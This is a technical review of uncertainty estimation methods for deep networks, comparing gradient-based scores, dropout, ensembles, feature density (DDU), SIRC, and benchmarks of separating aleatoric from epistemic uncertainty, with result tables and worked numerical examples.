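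The standard deviations of these AUROC values between folds were at most 0.03 points, so the gains are unlikely to come from how the images were split. But these deviations don't include the variation from retraining the detector. Some results for single methods differ between the paper and the *Supplementary Material to Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*. The AUROC for dropout on KITTI is 97.60 in one and 95.43 in the other, and for gradient scores on COCO it is 88.07 and 86.94. These differences are larger than the gains from adding gradients. The AUROC values for the two large combinations are the same in both documents.

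Gradient scores seem to help much more when the baseline is dropout or an ensemble alone. But the dropout and ensemble features contained only the spread of the outputs, because Riedlinger and colleagues don't consider the average outputs a measure of uncertainty. The supplementary material shows how much the averages help on Pascal VOC.

| Method and measure | Spread only | Spread and averages | Spread and gradient scores |
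|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, AUROC | 96.72 | 97.42 | 97.65 |
| Ensemble, AUROC | 96.87 | 97.62 | 97.85 |
| Dropout, R² | 61.63 | 68.33 | 70.30 |
| Ensemble, R² | 61.48 | 68.88 | 71.22 |

The average outputs alone improve results about three quarters as much as the gradient scores do. The combination of all four feature sets is a fairer test, because MetaDetect already includes the full output of one detector. This combination also did better than dropout and the ensemble with both spreads and averages, which had an AUROC of 97.69 and an R² of 69.60.

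Riedlinger and colleagues tested three other detectors, and adding gradient scores to MetaDetect helped on all of them. The largest gain in explained variance was for Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC, from 47.92 to 63.64 per cent. On Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, dropout added almost nothing once the meta-classifier had the gradient scores and MetaDetect. This is weak evidence about dropout in general, because their version of it worked badly on these detectors. For RetinaNet on Pascal VOC, dropout's AUROC was 72.90, compared with 87.53 for the detector's own score. They reported ensembles only for YOLOv3, so the evidence for adding gradient scores to a good measure of model uncertainty comes from that one detector.

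### Pedestrians and running time

The KITTI test images contain 1,152 pedestrians. Riedlinger and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it missed about 100 of them, then counted the remaining false pedestrian boxes. Compared with the detector's own score, gradient scores alone and MetaDetect alone each removed nearly 100 false boxes. Adding gradient scores to the other three feature sets removed about 100 more than those sets alone, and the full combination left about 250 fewer than the detector's score. The benefit shrank at thresholds that missed more than 200 pedestrians. This result is more useful than the 0.18-point gain in AUROC on the same dataset because it concerns a class and a range of thresholds that matter for driving.

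A small gain in AUROC doesn't guarantee fewer errors after the most doubtful predictions are discarded. *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two predictors of whether a region in a labelled street scene was completely wrong. The first had an AUROC of 84.20 and the second 83.75. When each predictor discarded the most doubtful tenth of the regions in every image, 24.7 per cent of the remaining regions were wrong with the first and 24.5 per cent with the second. The AUROC pooled regions from all images, whereas the failure rates gave each image equal weight.

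Replacing the detector's score with the meta-classifier's probability should also improve the detections themselves. Mean average precision, the usual measure, summarises precision over all levels of recall and averages it over the classes. With gradient scores alone, the highest mean average precision across thresholds was the same as with the detector's score. Adding gradient scores to the other feature sets helped slightly, and only at high thresholds.

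The order of the steps may have limited this gain. Riedlinger and colleagues used the original score to choose which overlapping boxes to delete and used the new probabilities only afterwards. *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors* (Zhou and Jia, 2026) compared both orders on images of crowds with 7,246 people, using features adapted from MetaDetect but no gradient scores. The detector found 5,719 people when the new probabilities were used only after the deletion and 6,002 when they were also used to choose which boxes to delete.

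Gradient scores took little time to compute. On KITTI, YOLOv3 processed 43.5 images per second by itself, 34.8 with gradients from the last layer, 31.5 with dropout and 9.2 with an ensemble whose members ran one after another. Dropout was this fast because only the end of the network had to run 30 times. At these speeds, running dropout, the ensemble and the gradients in sequence would take about 124 milliseconds per image. The gradients account for only about 6 of those, so they would add little time for someone who already runs an ensemble.

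### Non-redundant but not independent

Riedlinger and colleagues concluded in a 2022 version of the paper that gradient uncertainty "adds orthogonal information to output-based methods", and the published version still calls the information orthogonal. The experiments support this claim in the sense that the gradient scores are not redundant, since adding them improved a meta-classifier that already used all the other features. But the results contradict the claim if "orthogonal" means that the scores are independent of those features.

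On Pascal VOC, gradient scores alone explained 62.50 per cent of the variance in IoU, and the other three sets of features explained 69.38 per cent. All four sets together explained 72.26 per cent, so adding the gradient scores gained only 2.88 points. The gradient scores must overlap with the other features, because the shares of variance explained by independent sets can't add up to more than 100 per cent, and these add up to about 132 per cent.

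Combining two strongly correlated scores can still improve on either one alone. Suppose each score equals the true risk of error plus noise, where the risk has a variance of 1 and the noise in each score has a variance of 0.25. If the noise terms are independent, the correlation between the scores is 0.8. Averaging the scores halves the noise variance to 0.125, even though both measure the same thing.

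Dropout and ensembles are a real example, since both are meant to measure model uncertainty. With spreads and averages as features, adding dropout to an ensemble raised the AUROC on COCO by 0.40 points, from 90.75 to 91.15, though it added very little on Pascal VOC and nothing on KITTI. Gradient scores added not much more to the other three sets on COCO, 0.51 points, so an improvement of this size doesn't show that they measure a new source of uncertainty.

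The gain may not require gradients. As with the digit classifiers, the gradient in the last layer depends only on the output errors and the features entering that layer. None of the other feature sets included these internal features. By Igoe and colleagues' argument, adding a few summaries of them to the meta-classifier might have worked as well, but Riedlinger and colleagues didn't try it. Gradients from earlier layers added little to error detection. On KITTI, the AUROC was 98.04 with the last layer alone and 98.19 with the last five, though the explained variance rose from 84.35 to 86.24 per cent.

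The paper's title calls gradient scores a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In support, Riedlinger and colleagues prove that gradients are larger on average for wrong predictions than for correct ones if and only if gradient size covaries positively with the network's local error rate. This holds whatever causes the errors. Suppose half of all distant shapes of a certain kind are cars and half are vans. An ideal classifier trained on unlimited data would give each class a probability of 0.5, and p − g, the difference between the probabilities and the label, would still have a length of 0.71. The gradient would stay large even though there was nothing more to learn. Varying the amount of training data, as Kendall and Gal did, would have been a better test of the title's claim.

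Riedlinger and colleagues also say that they didn't test how well the scores detect unfamiliar objects, partly because detection research has no settled definition of them. An ensemble might contribute more to detecting unfamiliar objects than it does on familiar test images, where model uncertainty may be small. Riedlinger and colleagues didn't model noise in the camera images either, so their experiments test only half of the combination that Oberdiek and colleagues suggested.

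### One gradient per pixel

*Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Maag and Riedlinger, 2023) extended gradient scores to semantic segmentation. An image can have a million pixels, and computing a separate gradient for each in the ordinary way would take far too long. In the last layer, however, each gradient norm is again a softmax factor times a feature factor, so a single run of the network gives all the scores. Computing them increased the running time by about 1 per cent, whereas 25 dropout runs more than doubled it.

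The gradient score was about as good as the top softmax probability at ranking individual pixels by their risk of error, slightly better on one network and slightly worse on another. Both were much better than the mutual information from dropout.

Maag and Riedlinger then averaged the scores over each predicted region and added them to MetaSeg, an existing set of features that describes a region's softmax output and shape. This raised the AUROC for detecting completely wrong regions by up to 1.02 points and the explained variance in IoU by up to 3.98 points. They call the information "partially orthogonal", which is a better description than the detection paper's. They compared the gradient scores with dropout and ensembles but never combined them with either.

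They did test unfamiliar objects, which are a particular problem for segmentation. In his dissertation, *Methods and Applications of Uncertainty Quantification for Object Recognition*, Riedlinger (2023) gives the example of a giraffe in a European street. A segmentation network usually has no "background" or "unknown" class, so it has to label the giraffe as one of the classes it was trained on. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, in per cent, for finding the pixels of such objects in four datasets.

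| Score | LostAndFound | Fishyscapes | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 2.9 | 0.3 | 17.7 | 1.1 |
| Dropout | 36.8 | 14.4 | 28.9 | 4.9 |
| Top softmax probability | 30.1 | 5.6 | 28.0 | 15.7 |
| Softmax entropy | 52.0 | 14.0 | 31.6 | 20.6 |
| Gradient score, uniform label | 69.3 | 26.9 | 42.8 | 16.5 |

The gradient score was the best of these on three datasets, but entropy was better on the fourth. Three methods trained on extra examples of unfamiliar objects. Two of them did better than the gradient score on all four datasets, scoring up to 85.5 on RoadAnomaly21, and the third did worse on all four.

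Maag and Riedlinger treat a high score as a sign of an unfamiliar object, while in GradNorm, which also uses a uniform label, a high score indicates a familiar input. The formula they print explains the difference, but it isn't the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For class k, that gradient is (pₖ − 1/C) times the features, where C is the number of classes, but the paper gives pₖ(1 − 1/C) times the features. The printed formula therefore doesn't give the correct value of zero when all classes are equally likely.

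With the norm used in this test, the printed formula gives a score proportional to the size of the features times (Σ√pₖ)². The second factor measures how spread out the softmax output is, much as entropy does. It is 1.09 for probabilities of (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005), 2.56 for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and 3 for three equal probabilities. The good results in the table are therefore evidence for combining the softmax output with the features, not for gradients as such. The error has little effect on the scores computed with the predicted label. With the absolute norm, for example, it only halves every score.

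### Gradients and a learned variance

If a network that estimates distances uses its own prediction as the label, the loss is zero, as it is for a network that predicts the position of a box. Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025), in *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, avoid this by running the network on a second version of the photograph, for example a mirror image. They flip the resulting depth map back and use it as the label. The loss for each pixel is the squared difference between the two estimates, and the score comes from the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's features.

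Some depth networks also output a variance σ² for each pixel, like those of Kendall and Gal. For these, Hornauer and colleagues use the loss

(d − d′)² + λσ²

where d and d′ are the two depth estimates and λ is a constant that sets the weight of the variance. The gradient score thus includes an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. They report that it indicates errors better than the network's variance does by itself, and that the gradients work better than the loss from which they come. The method doesn't use a known level of camera noise, however, and it leaves out model uncertainty.

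## Feature density combined with softmax entropy

A gradient score computed on a network's last layer depends only on the features and the softmax output. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) also uses these two quantities, but separately and without gradients. Its method, DDU, measures aleatoric uncertainty by softmax entropy and epistemic uncertainty by feature density, which is how common an input's features are among the training examples. DDU needs one trained network and one run per input, and it puts no distribution over the weights.

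### One Gaussian per class

1. Train a classifier as usual, with some constraints on its layers that are explained below.
2. Run the training images through it and record their features.
3. For each class c, calculate the average μ and the covariance Σ of the features. These define a Gaussian, a normal distribution in many dimensions.
4. For a new input with features z, add up the densities of all the Gaussians at z, weighting each by its class's share π of the training data.
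5. If the total is below a threshold, treat the input as unfamiliar and ignore the predicted class. Otherwise, use the softmax entropy to judge whether the input is ambiguous.

The total density is

q(z) = Σ_c π_c · N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

where N is the density of a Gaussian. Mukhoti and colleagues set the threshold so that 99 per cent of the training images are above it, which requires no unfamiliar examples.

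Suppose a network distinguishes 1s from 7s using two features. The 1s are centred at (−2, 0) and the 7s at (2, 0), both with a variance of 1 in each direction. The ideal softmax output then depends only on the horizontal feature.

| Input | Features | Probability of 7 | Entropy | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | (2, 0) | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 0.080 |
| Digit halfway between 1 and 7 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.022 |
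| Shoe | (0, 6) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Handbag | (2, 6) | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The ambiguous digit and the shoe have the same entropy, but the shoe's density is tens of millions of times lower. The handbag has the same entropy as a clear 7, and only density distinguishes the two.

The example works because the two classes are close together. If they were centred at −6 and 6, the density halfway between them would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and DDU would reject the ambiguous digit as unfamiliar. Ambiguous digits in the training data reduce this problem, because they widen the Gaussians.

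Mukhoti and colleagues also explain why the softmax entropy of a single network can't measure both input uncertainty and model uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble has the same total entropy on two inputs. The total is the average entropy of the members plus the mutual information, which measures model uncertainty, so the input with the higher mutual information must have the lower average entropy. At least one member therefore has lower entropy on the input with higher model uncertainty than on the other input, and training a single network might produce that member.

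The Gaussians fitted to the features could also replace the softmax as the classifier, but a good fit doesn't guarantee good class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, they were almost as accurate as the softmax (95.9 per cent against 96.0), but their calibration error was 4.1 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for the softmax.

### Feature collapse

The network in the example needs only the horizontal feature to tell 1s from 7s, so nothing in training makes it keep the vertical one. Without the vertical feature, the shoe and the ambiguous digit would have identical features, and no density estimate could separate them. Researchers call this feature collapse. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent it by penalising gradients with respect to the input that are too large or too small. Their method, DUQ,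 is one of those Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich compared.

The aim is to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs:

K₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K₂ · d(x, x′)

Here f(x) stands for the features of x, and K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents different inputs from having the same features, and the upper bound prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

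DDU relies on residual connections and spectral normalisation, which take less computation than DUQ's penalty. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving x + g(x), so the result can retain information in x that g discards. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer's weights can increase the distance between two inputs. If g multiplies distances by at most c, two inputs a distance d apart produce results between (1 − c)d and (1 + c)d apart. With c = 0.5, inputs 10 apart produce results between 5 and 15 apart.

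The lower bound is useful only if c is below 1. In their experiment with digits, Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a limit of 3 per layer, which does not guarantee that the network preserves distances. They also made two other changes to preserve more of the input. Their network shrinks an image by averaging every four pixels, where the usual design keeps only one, and its units keep a small slope for negative values.

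Spectral normalisation made little difference in most of Mukhoti and colleagues' tests. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the density score's AUROC from 96.1 to 97.9 per cent on house numbers and by less than half a point on two other sets of unfamiliar images. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC on TinyImageNet from 78.1 to 83.1 per cent but had no effect on house numbers. They suggest that the residual connections matter more.

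### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar images

One experiment tested whether DDU separates ambiguity from unfamiliarity. Its training set mixed 60,000 ordinary handwritten digits with 60,000 ambiguous ones, made by blending two digits in the latent space of an image generator. Three networks were trained on this mixture, and the experiment measured how well each score distinguished new digits of both kinds from pictures of clothing. The AUROC values in this part are percentages.

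| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small, early design) | 84.2 | 71.4 |
| VGG-16 (no residual connections) | 84.0 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.0 | 99.9 |

Entropy did about equally well on all three networks, because it was high for ambiguous digits and for many pictures of clothing. Density was almost perfect on the distance-preserving network. However, the networks differ in more than how well they preserve distances. The test also favoured DDU, because half of the training images were ambiguous and Mukhoti and colleagues had used an ensemble's mutual information to filter out ambiguous images that looked like junk. An ambiguous digit of a kind rare in the training data would be a harder case.

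Like Kendall and Gal, they varied the amount of training data. As it grew, density on test images rose, while average entropy showed no steady trend. The rise in density is partly an artefact, because 1 per cent of the mixed digits is only about 120 images per class, too few to estimate the covariance of hundreds of features. The average log density was about −270 trillion with 1 per cent of the data, compared with −1,279 with 10 per cent. They also report correlations of 0.81 and 0.96 between low density and an ensemble's mutual information, but each is based on only three training set sizes.

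DDU was compared on standard tests with ensembles of five networks, or three for ImageNet. ImageNet-O is a collection of unfamiliar images chosen because they fool an ImageNet network.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy | Feature density (DDU) | Ensemble, total entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
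| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 77.4 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 81.5 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 50.4 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 58.0 |

DDU matched or beat the ensembles in most rows at a fraction of the computation, though the ensembles classified familiar images more accurately (82.8 per cent against 81.0 on CIFAR-100). The largest gap, on house numbers with CIFAR-100, can't be credited to density alone, because the ensemble's members had no spectral normalisation. Entropy alone reached 85.4 in a single network with spectral normalisation.

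Density also worked well for choosing which images to label. From a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous digits, selecting low-density images gave a network 70 per cent accuracy with 240 labelled examples. Selecting by softmax entropy never raised accuracy above about 50 per cent, because it kept picking ambiguous digits. Selecting by an ensemble's mutual information also avoided this problem, but selecting by the ensemble's total entropy did worse than using density. Mukhoti and colleagues added tests on semantic segmentation to the version published in 2023.

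### Errors on corrupted images

None of these experiments measures how well density predicts mistakes. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this on images with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other corruption, and on street scenes from a driving simulator with varying rain and time of day. They measured the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from correct ones, although they call this "calibration".

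| Score | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Street scenes, corrupted | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

Density came last in three of the four tests and only just beat another feature-density method on the corrupted street scenes. In the simulator, it was worse than chance. A likely reason is that features reflect much more than whether the prediction is right. Rain can make a whole scene unusual while the road stays easy to recognise, so a score that flags every rainy pixel will be bad at detecting errors even though it detects rain well.

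SNGP also uses spectral normalisation, but it computes its uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities. Postels and colleagues say that it consistently beat softmax entropy, although it was very slightly behind in the simulator. They advise against relying on feature density alone to judge whether predictions are correct. They also found only a weak link between the strength of the distance constraint and the quality of DDU's scores on rotated digits. They suggest this is because pixel-by-pixel distances between images don't mean much.

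Mukhoti and colleagues have an answer, since DDU never uses density to judge familiar inputs. It uses the softmax for those, and temperature scaling can calibrate the softmax without changing the density. But *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) warns that calibration done after training can fail under even a mild shift in the data, the condition Postels and colleagues were testing.

Their experiment also scored only density, leaving out the entropy half of the method. DDU has no single combined score, so testing both together would require a rule for merging them. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses softmax entropy alone when a DDU user wants to reject doubtful predictions.

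Separate scores are more useful when they lead to different actions. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that withholds the explanation of a prediction if epistemic uncertainty is high. Otherwise, the method shows the user a similar example from another class if aleatoric uncertainty is high, or lists the most important inputs if it is low.

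### Does density answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues also apply their criticism of out-of-distribution scores, described earlier, to feature density, and some of their experiments test very similar scores.

They trained a standard ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features, and a distance score based on one Gaussian per class had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. The training task had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Spectral normalisation might have helped, but the network already had residual connections, which Mukhoti and colleagues consider more important.

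A density estimate may not use the information in the features well, even when the features contain what is needed. On ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues kept only the main directions of variation in the features, choosing the number of directions that worked best for each set of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC of the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance which kind to expect.

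They also found that a model that fits the familiar features better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar images. When they gradually replaced the Gaussians' fitted covariances with a generic one, the fit to familiar images got worse, but detection steadily improved.

Their one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Familiar inputs have a mean of 0, unfamiliar ones have a mean of 2, and both have a variance of 1. The correct density for the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same score, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong density, centred far to the left, ranks inputs by how far right they are, and its AUROC is 0.92.

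That advantage depends on knowing where the unfamiliar inputs are. If their mean were −2 instead, AUROC would be 0.08 with the wrong density and still 0.86 with the correct one. Density is therefore a sensible default when unfamiliar inputs could come from anywhere, though it is rarely the best detector for any particular kind.

### SIRC

A detector often doesn't need to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) considers a system that should reject both unfamiliar inputs and familiar ones it would misclassify. Such a system can confuse these two groups with each other, as long as it separates both from the familiar inputs it classifies correctly.

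A score that better separates familiar from unfamiliar images can be worse at picking out correct predictions. On one pair of datasets, Xia and Bouganis found that the energy score beat softmax confidence at separating familiar from unfamiliar images only because it gave misclassified familiar images higher scores. It was no better at separating unfamiliar images from correct predictions.

Their own method, SIRC, starts from softmax confidence and uses a feature score only when that score is unusually low. If p is the top softmax probability and the feature score is k standard deviations below its average on familiar images, the combined doubt is

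(1 − p) · (1 + exp(k − 3))

For a typical familiar image, k is 0 and the second factor is 1.05, so the combined doubt depends almost entirely on the softmax. The factor is 2 at k = 3 and about 21 at k = 6. A prediction with 95 per cent confidence has a combined doubt of 0.05 if its features are typical and 1.05 if k is 6. SIRC rejects the prediction with k = 6 before one with typical features and only 60 per cent confidence, which has a combined doubt of 0.42.

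Xia and Bouganis tried two feature scores in place of DDU's density: the size of the features, as in GradNorm, and the "residual", the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of variation in familiar images. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, averaged over five training runs and nine sets of unfamiliar images. Each score is used to distinguish the images in question from correctly classified ones. In the last column, the threshold accepts 95 per cent of correct predictions.

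| Score | AUROC for errors (%) | AUROC for unfamiliar images (%) | Unfamiliar images accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 90.4 | 91.0 | 43.3 |
| Residual | 47.6 | 58.5 | 79.0 |
| Energy | 82.1 | 92.1 | 35.3 |
| GradNorm | 60.2 | 85.2 | 44.4 |
| SIRC (softmax and residual) | over 90.2 | 92.6 | 35.0 |

The residual by itself was useless for detecting errors and poor at detecting unfamiliar images, but it complemented the softmax. Combining it with the top softmax probability cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 43.3 to 35.0 per cent. Using softmax entropy instead of the top probability reduced the share further, to 30.1 per cent.

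Much of the gain came from one artificial dataset of random noise images, on which the share accepted fell from 56.8 to 11.0 per cent. Without that dataset, the average falls only from 41.6 to 38.0 per cent. SIRC made no real difference on classes similar to the familiar ones. A bad feature score does little harm. On frames from colonoscopy videos, where the residual was worse than chance, SIRC accepted 27.3 per cent, compared with 26.5 per cent for the softmax.

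GradNorm, a gradient score, detected errors with an AUROC of 60.2 on this network and 50.2 on a DenseNet, where it did about as well as guessing. Riedlinger and colleagues' gradient scores did much better at finding false bounding boxes, but they use the predicted label, which keeps them close to softmax confidence.

In *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (2024), Xia and Bouganis report that different feature scores suit different kinds of unfamiliar image. Their extended method, SIRC+, uses several of these scores at once and improves results more consistently.

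Franc and co-authors describe SIRC as a heuristic, and its formula behaves oddly when the softmax is certain. If the softmax gives a class a probability of 1 but there is a 90 per cent chance that the input is unfamiliar, accepting the prediction would be a mistake at least 90 per cent of the time. SIRC still assigns the prediction zero uncertainty, because it multiplies by 1 − p, where p is the softmax probability. A rule that minimised expected losses would add the risk of unfamiliarity to the risk of error. Like gradient scores, SIRC can therefore miss some very confident mistakes, although highly unusual features can outweigh any confidence short of certainty.

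### Adding Bayesian sampling

All these experiments compare the feature scores with ensembles and dropout as competing methods. Mukhoti and colleagues compared density with an ensemble's mutual information but didn't combine the two. Li and colleagues didn't add a feature score to their Bayesian last layer either. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) builds feature density into a single network's predictions, also without sampling weights.

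A combination may help because density and ensembles have different weaknesses. An ensemble can miss an unfamiliar input if all its members extrapolate in the same way, as Mukhoti and colleagues say often happens on the Two Moons data. Density can detect such an input if its features are unusual. But density was poor at finding errors on corrupted images, where dropout and ensembles did best. A meta-classifier could take density, softmax entropy and mutual information as inputs, and leaving out one at a time would show what each contributes. Each ensemble member could also have its own Gaussians, so an input whose features collapse in one network might still stand out in another.

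## Testing on ImageNet whether the two uncertainties can be separated

A meta-classifier is unlikely to gain much from receiving both an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate if the two rank the inputs in almost the same order. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) checked how often the two rankings nearly match in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplementing 19 methods and running them on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. None of the methods that split uncertainty into two parts disentangled them.

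### Methods and stand-ins for the truth

Twelve of the methods give a distribution over class probabilities for each image, so the entropy formula can split the total uncertainty into input and model uncertainty. They include Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and SNGP. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss, and SWAG fits one to weights saved during training. Evidential methods train one network to output the distribution over class probabilities directly, without sampling weights.

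The other seven methods are deterministic and return a single score. They include an ordinary softmax network as the baseline, temperature scaling, DDU, and networks with an extra output that predicts the loss. The Mahalanobis method changes the image slightly, much as ODIN does, and then measures how far the image's features are from those typical of each class.

The ImageNet networks all started from the same pretrained ResNet-50. Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to 14 ways of turning each distribution into a single score and used the best one for each task.

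To test aleatoric estimates, they needed to know how ambiguous each image was. They used ImageNet-ReaL, for which several people labelled each image, and treated the entropy of those labels as the image's true ambiguity. If six of ten people choose "laptop" and four choose "notebook", the entropy is 0.67 nats. Label entropy is a reasonable stand-in for ambiguity, but people who don't know dog breeds may also disagree about a dog's breed even when the picture is clear.

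For epistemic uncertainty, they tested whether a score was higher on mildly corrupted images than on clean ones. This test is more questionable, because blur and noise also hide details and make the right label more ambiguous. Lee and AlRegib had associated the same task with aleatoric uncertainty.

### Almost interchangeable pairs

Rank correlation compares two orderings, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. A different decomposition formula gave similar results.

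The two uncertainties should be somewhat correlated. Ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet, so a network has less experience with them and should be less sure about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less by comparing human label entropies with the methods' epistemic estimates. Noise in either quantity would lower the estimate, so the true correlation may be higher, but probably not high enough to explain values near 0.99.

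Scores from two different methods were easier to separate. The Mahalanobis score and the baseline's score had a rank correlation of only 0.15, which Mucsányi and colleagues consider a promising start. Low correlation alone does not show that the scores measure different uncertainties, since random scores would also be uncorrelated with the baseline. The Mahalanobis score did detect corrupted images and was unrelated to human disagreement, as an epistemic score should be. But the baseline also reacted to corruption, and its AUROC on that task must have been above 0.675, because DDU came last with that score.

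### Different winners for different tasks

| Task on ImageNet | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting corrupted images | Mahalanobis best, DDU worst |
| Matching human disagreement | Almost all methods between 0.37 and 0.46 in rank correlation |
| Detecting wrong predictions | Two evidential methods best, most others within 0.014 of the baseline's AUROC |
| Accuracy after rejecting doubtful images | Almost all methods about equal, few better than the baseline |
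| Calibration | Laplace and temperature scaling much better than the baseline |

Several of these wins have a simple explanation. The Mahalanobis method had been trained on corruptions of the same severity as the test images, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. The evidential networks classified images less accurately, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy. Laplace and temperature scaling used extra validation data.

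The epistemic component of a decomposition was often not the best score for detecting corrupted images, even among scores from the same method. Of the twelve distributional methods, an ensemble with a shared body and several output layers was the best at detecting these images, but it did no better than the baseline when it used the estimates from the entropy formula instead of its best scores.

Results on CIFAR-10, which has small images, were a poor guide to results on ImageNet. The ranking of methods differed substantially between the two datasets on nine of thirteen tasks. As corruption increased, scores became worse at detecting errors on CIFAR-10 but remained almost as good on ImageNet, even when accuracy fell below 25 per cent. Many of the experiments in earlier sections used CIFAR-10 or simpler data.

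### Why the estimates rise and fall together

One reason is the softmax. Suppose two networks each classify the same two images, choosing between two classes. On each image, the first class's lead over the second differs by one point between the networks.

| Leads of the two networks | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) | Epistemic (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.663 | 0.030 | 0.0150 |
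| 3.5 and 4.5 | 0.096 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

The networks disagree equally about the scores, but the epistemic estimate in nats is about 14 times lower for the second image, because a change of one point hardly moves a probability that is already close to 1. If the lead has a small standard deviation s across networks and the first class has a probability of about p, then

mutual information ≈ ½ s² · p(1 − p)

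The aleatoric part is roughly the entropy of p, which also rises and falls with p(1 − p). The two estimates can therefore rank images differently only if s varies between images.

Another reason is that a network trained on little data also estimates the noise badly. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained networks on between 1 and 100 per cent of CIFAR-10. The aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew, although the images were no less ambiguous. The estimates also depended on the method. They trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then tested them on near-squares. An ensemble gave mostly aleatoric uncertainty, as expected, while a Laplace approximation gave mostly epistemic uncertainty.

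### Vanishing disagreement

Large networks may also disagree too little. An average over many networks varies less than a single network does. If the probability of a class has a variance of 0.04 across single networks, it has a variance of only 0.004 across averages of ten. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, divided into equal groups of between one and twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information computed from their averages shrank and became slightly worse at detecting house numbers. The networks within each group still disagreed, but comparing the group averages leaves out that disagreement.

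Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like such a group because its layers average over many units. In ensembles of ten simple digit classifiers, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by learning which parts to switch off. The smaller networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks did, but their entropy was worse at detecting pictures of clothing than the softmax entropy of the intact network. Kirsch says the results fit the hypothesis but don't prove it.

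This collapse can't by itself explain the correlations on ImageNet, because dividing every epistemic estimate by 100 would leave their order unchanged. In the digit experiment, detection of clothing improved slightly with width. The collapse is a bigger problem when someone adds the epistemic and aleatoric estimates, because the total is then almost entirely aleatoric.

### Is mutual information the right measure?

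Wimmer and colleagues object to mutual information itself. They list properties that an epistemic measure should have and show that mutual information lacks several of them. The table illustrates the problem with a coin whose probability of heads is unknown. In each row, the listed probabilities are equally likely.

| Possible probabilities of heads | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) | Epistemic (variance) |
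|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.083 |
| Only 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
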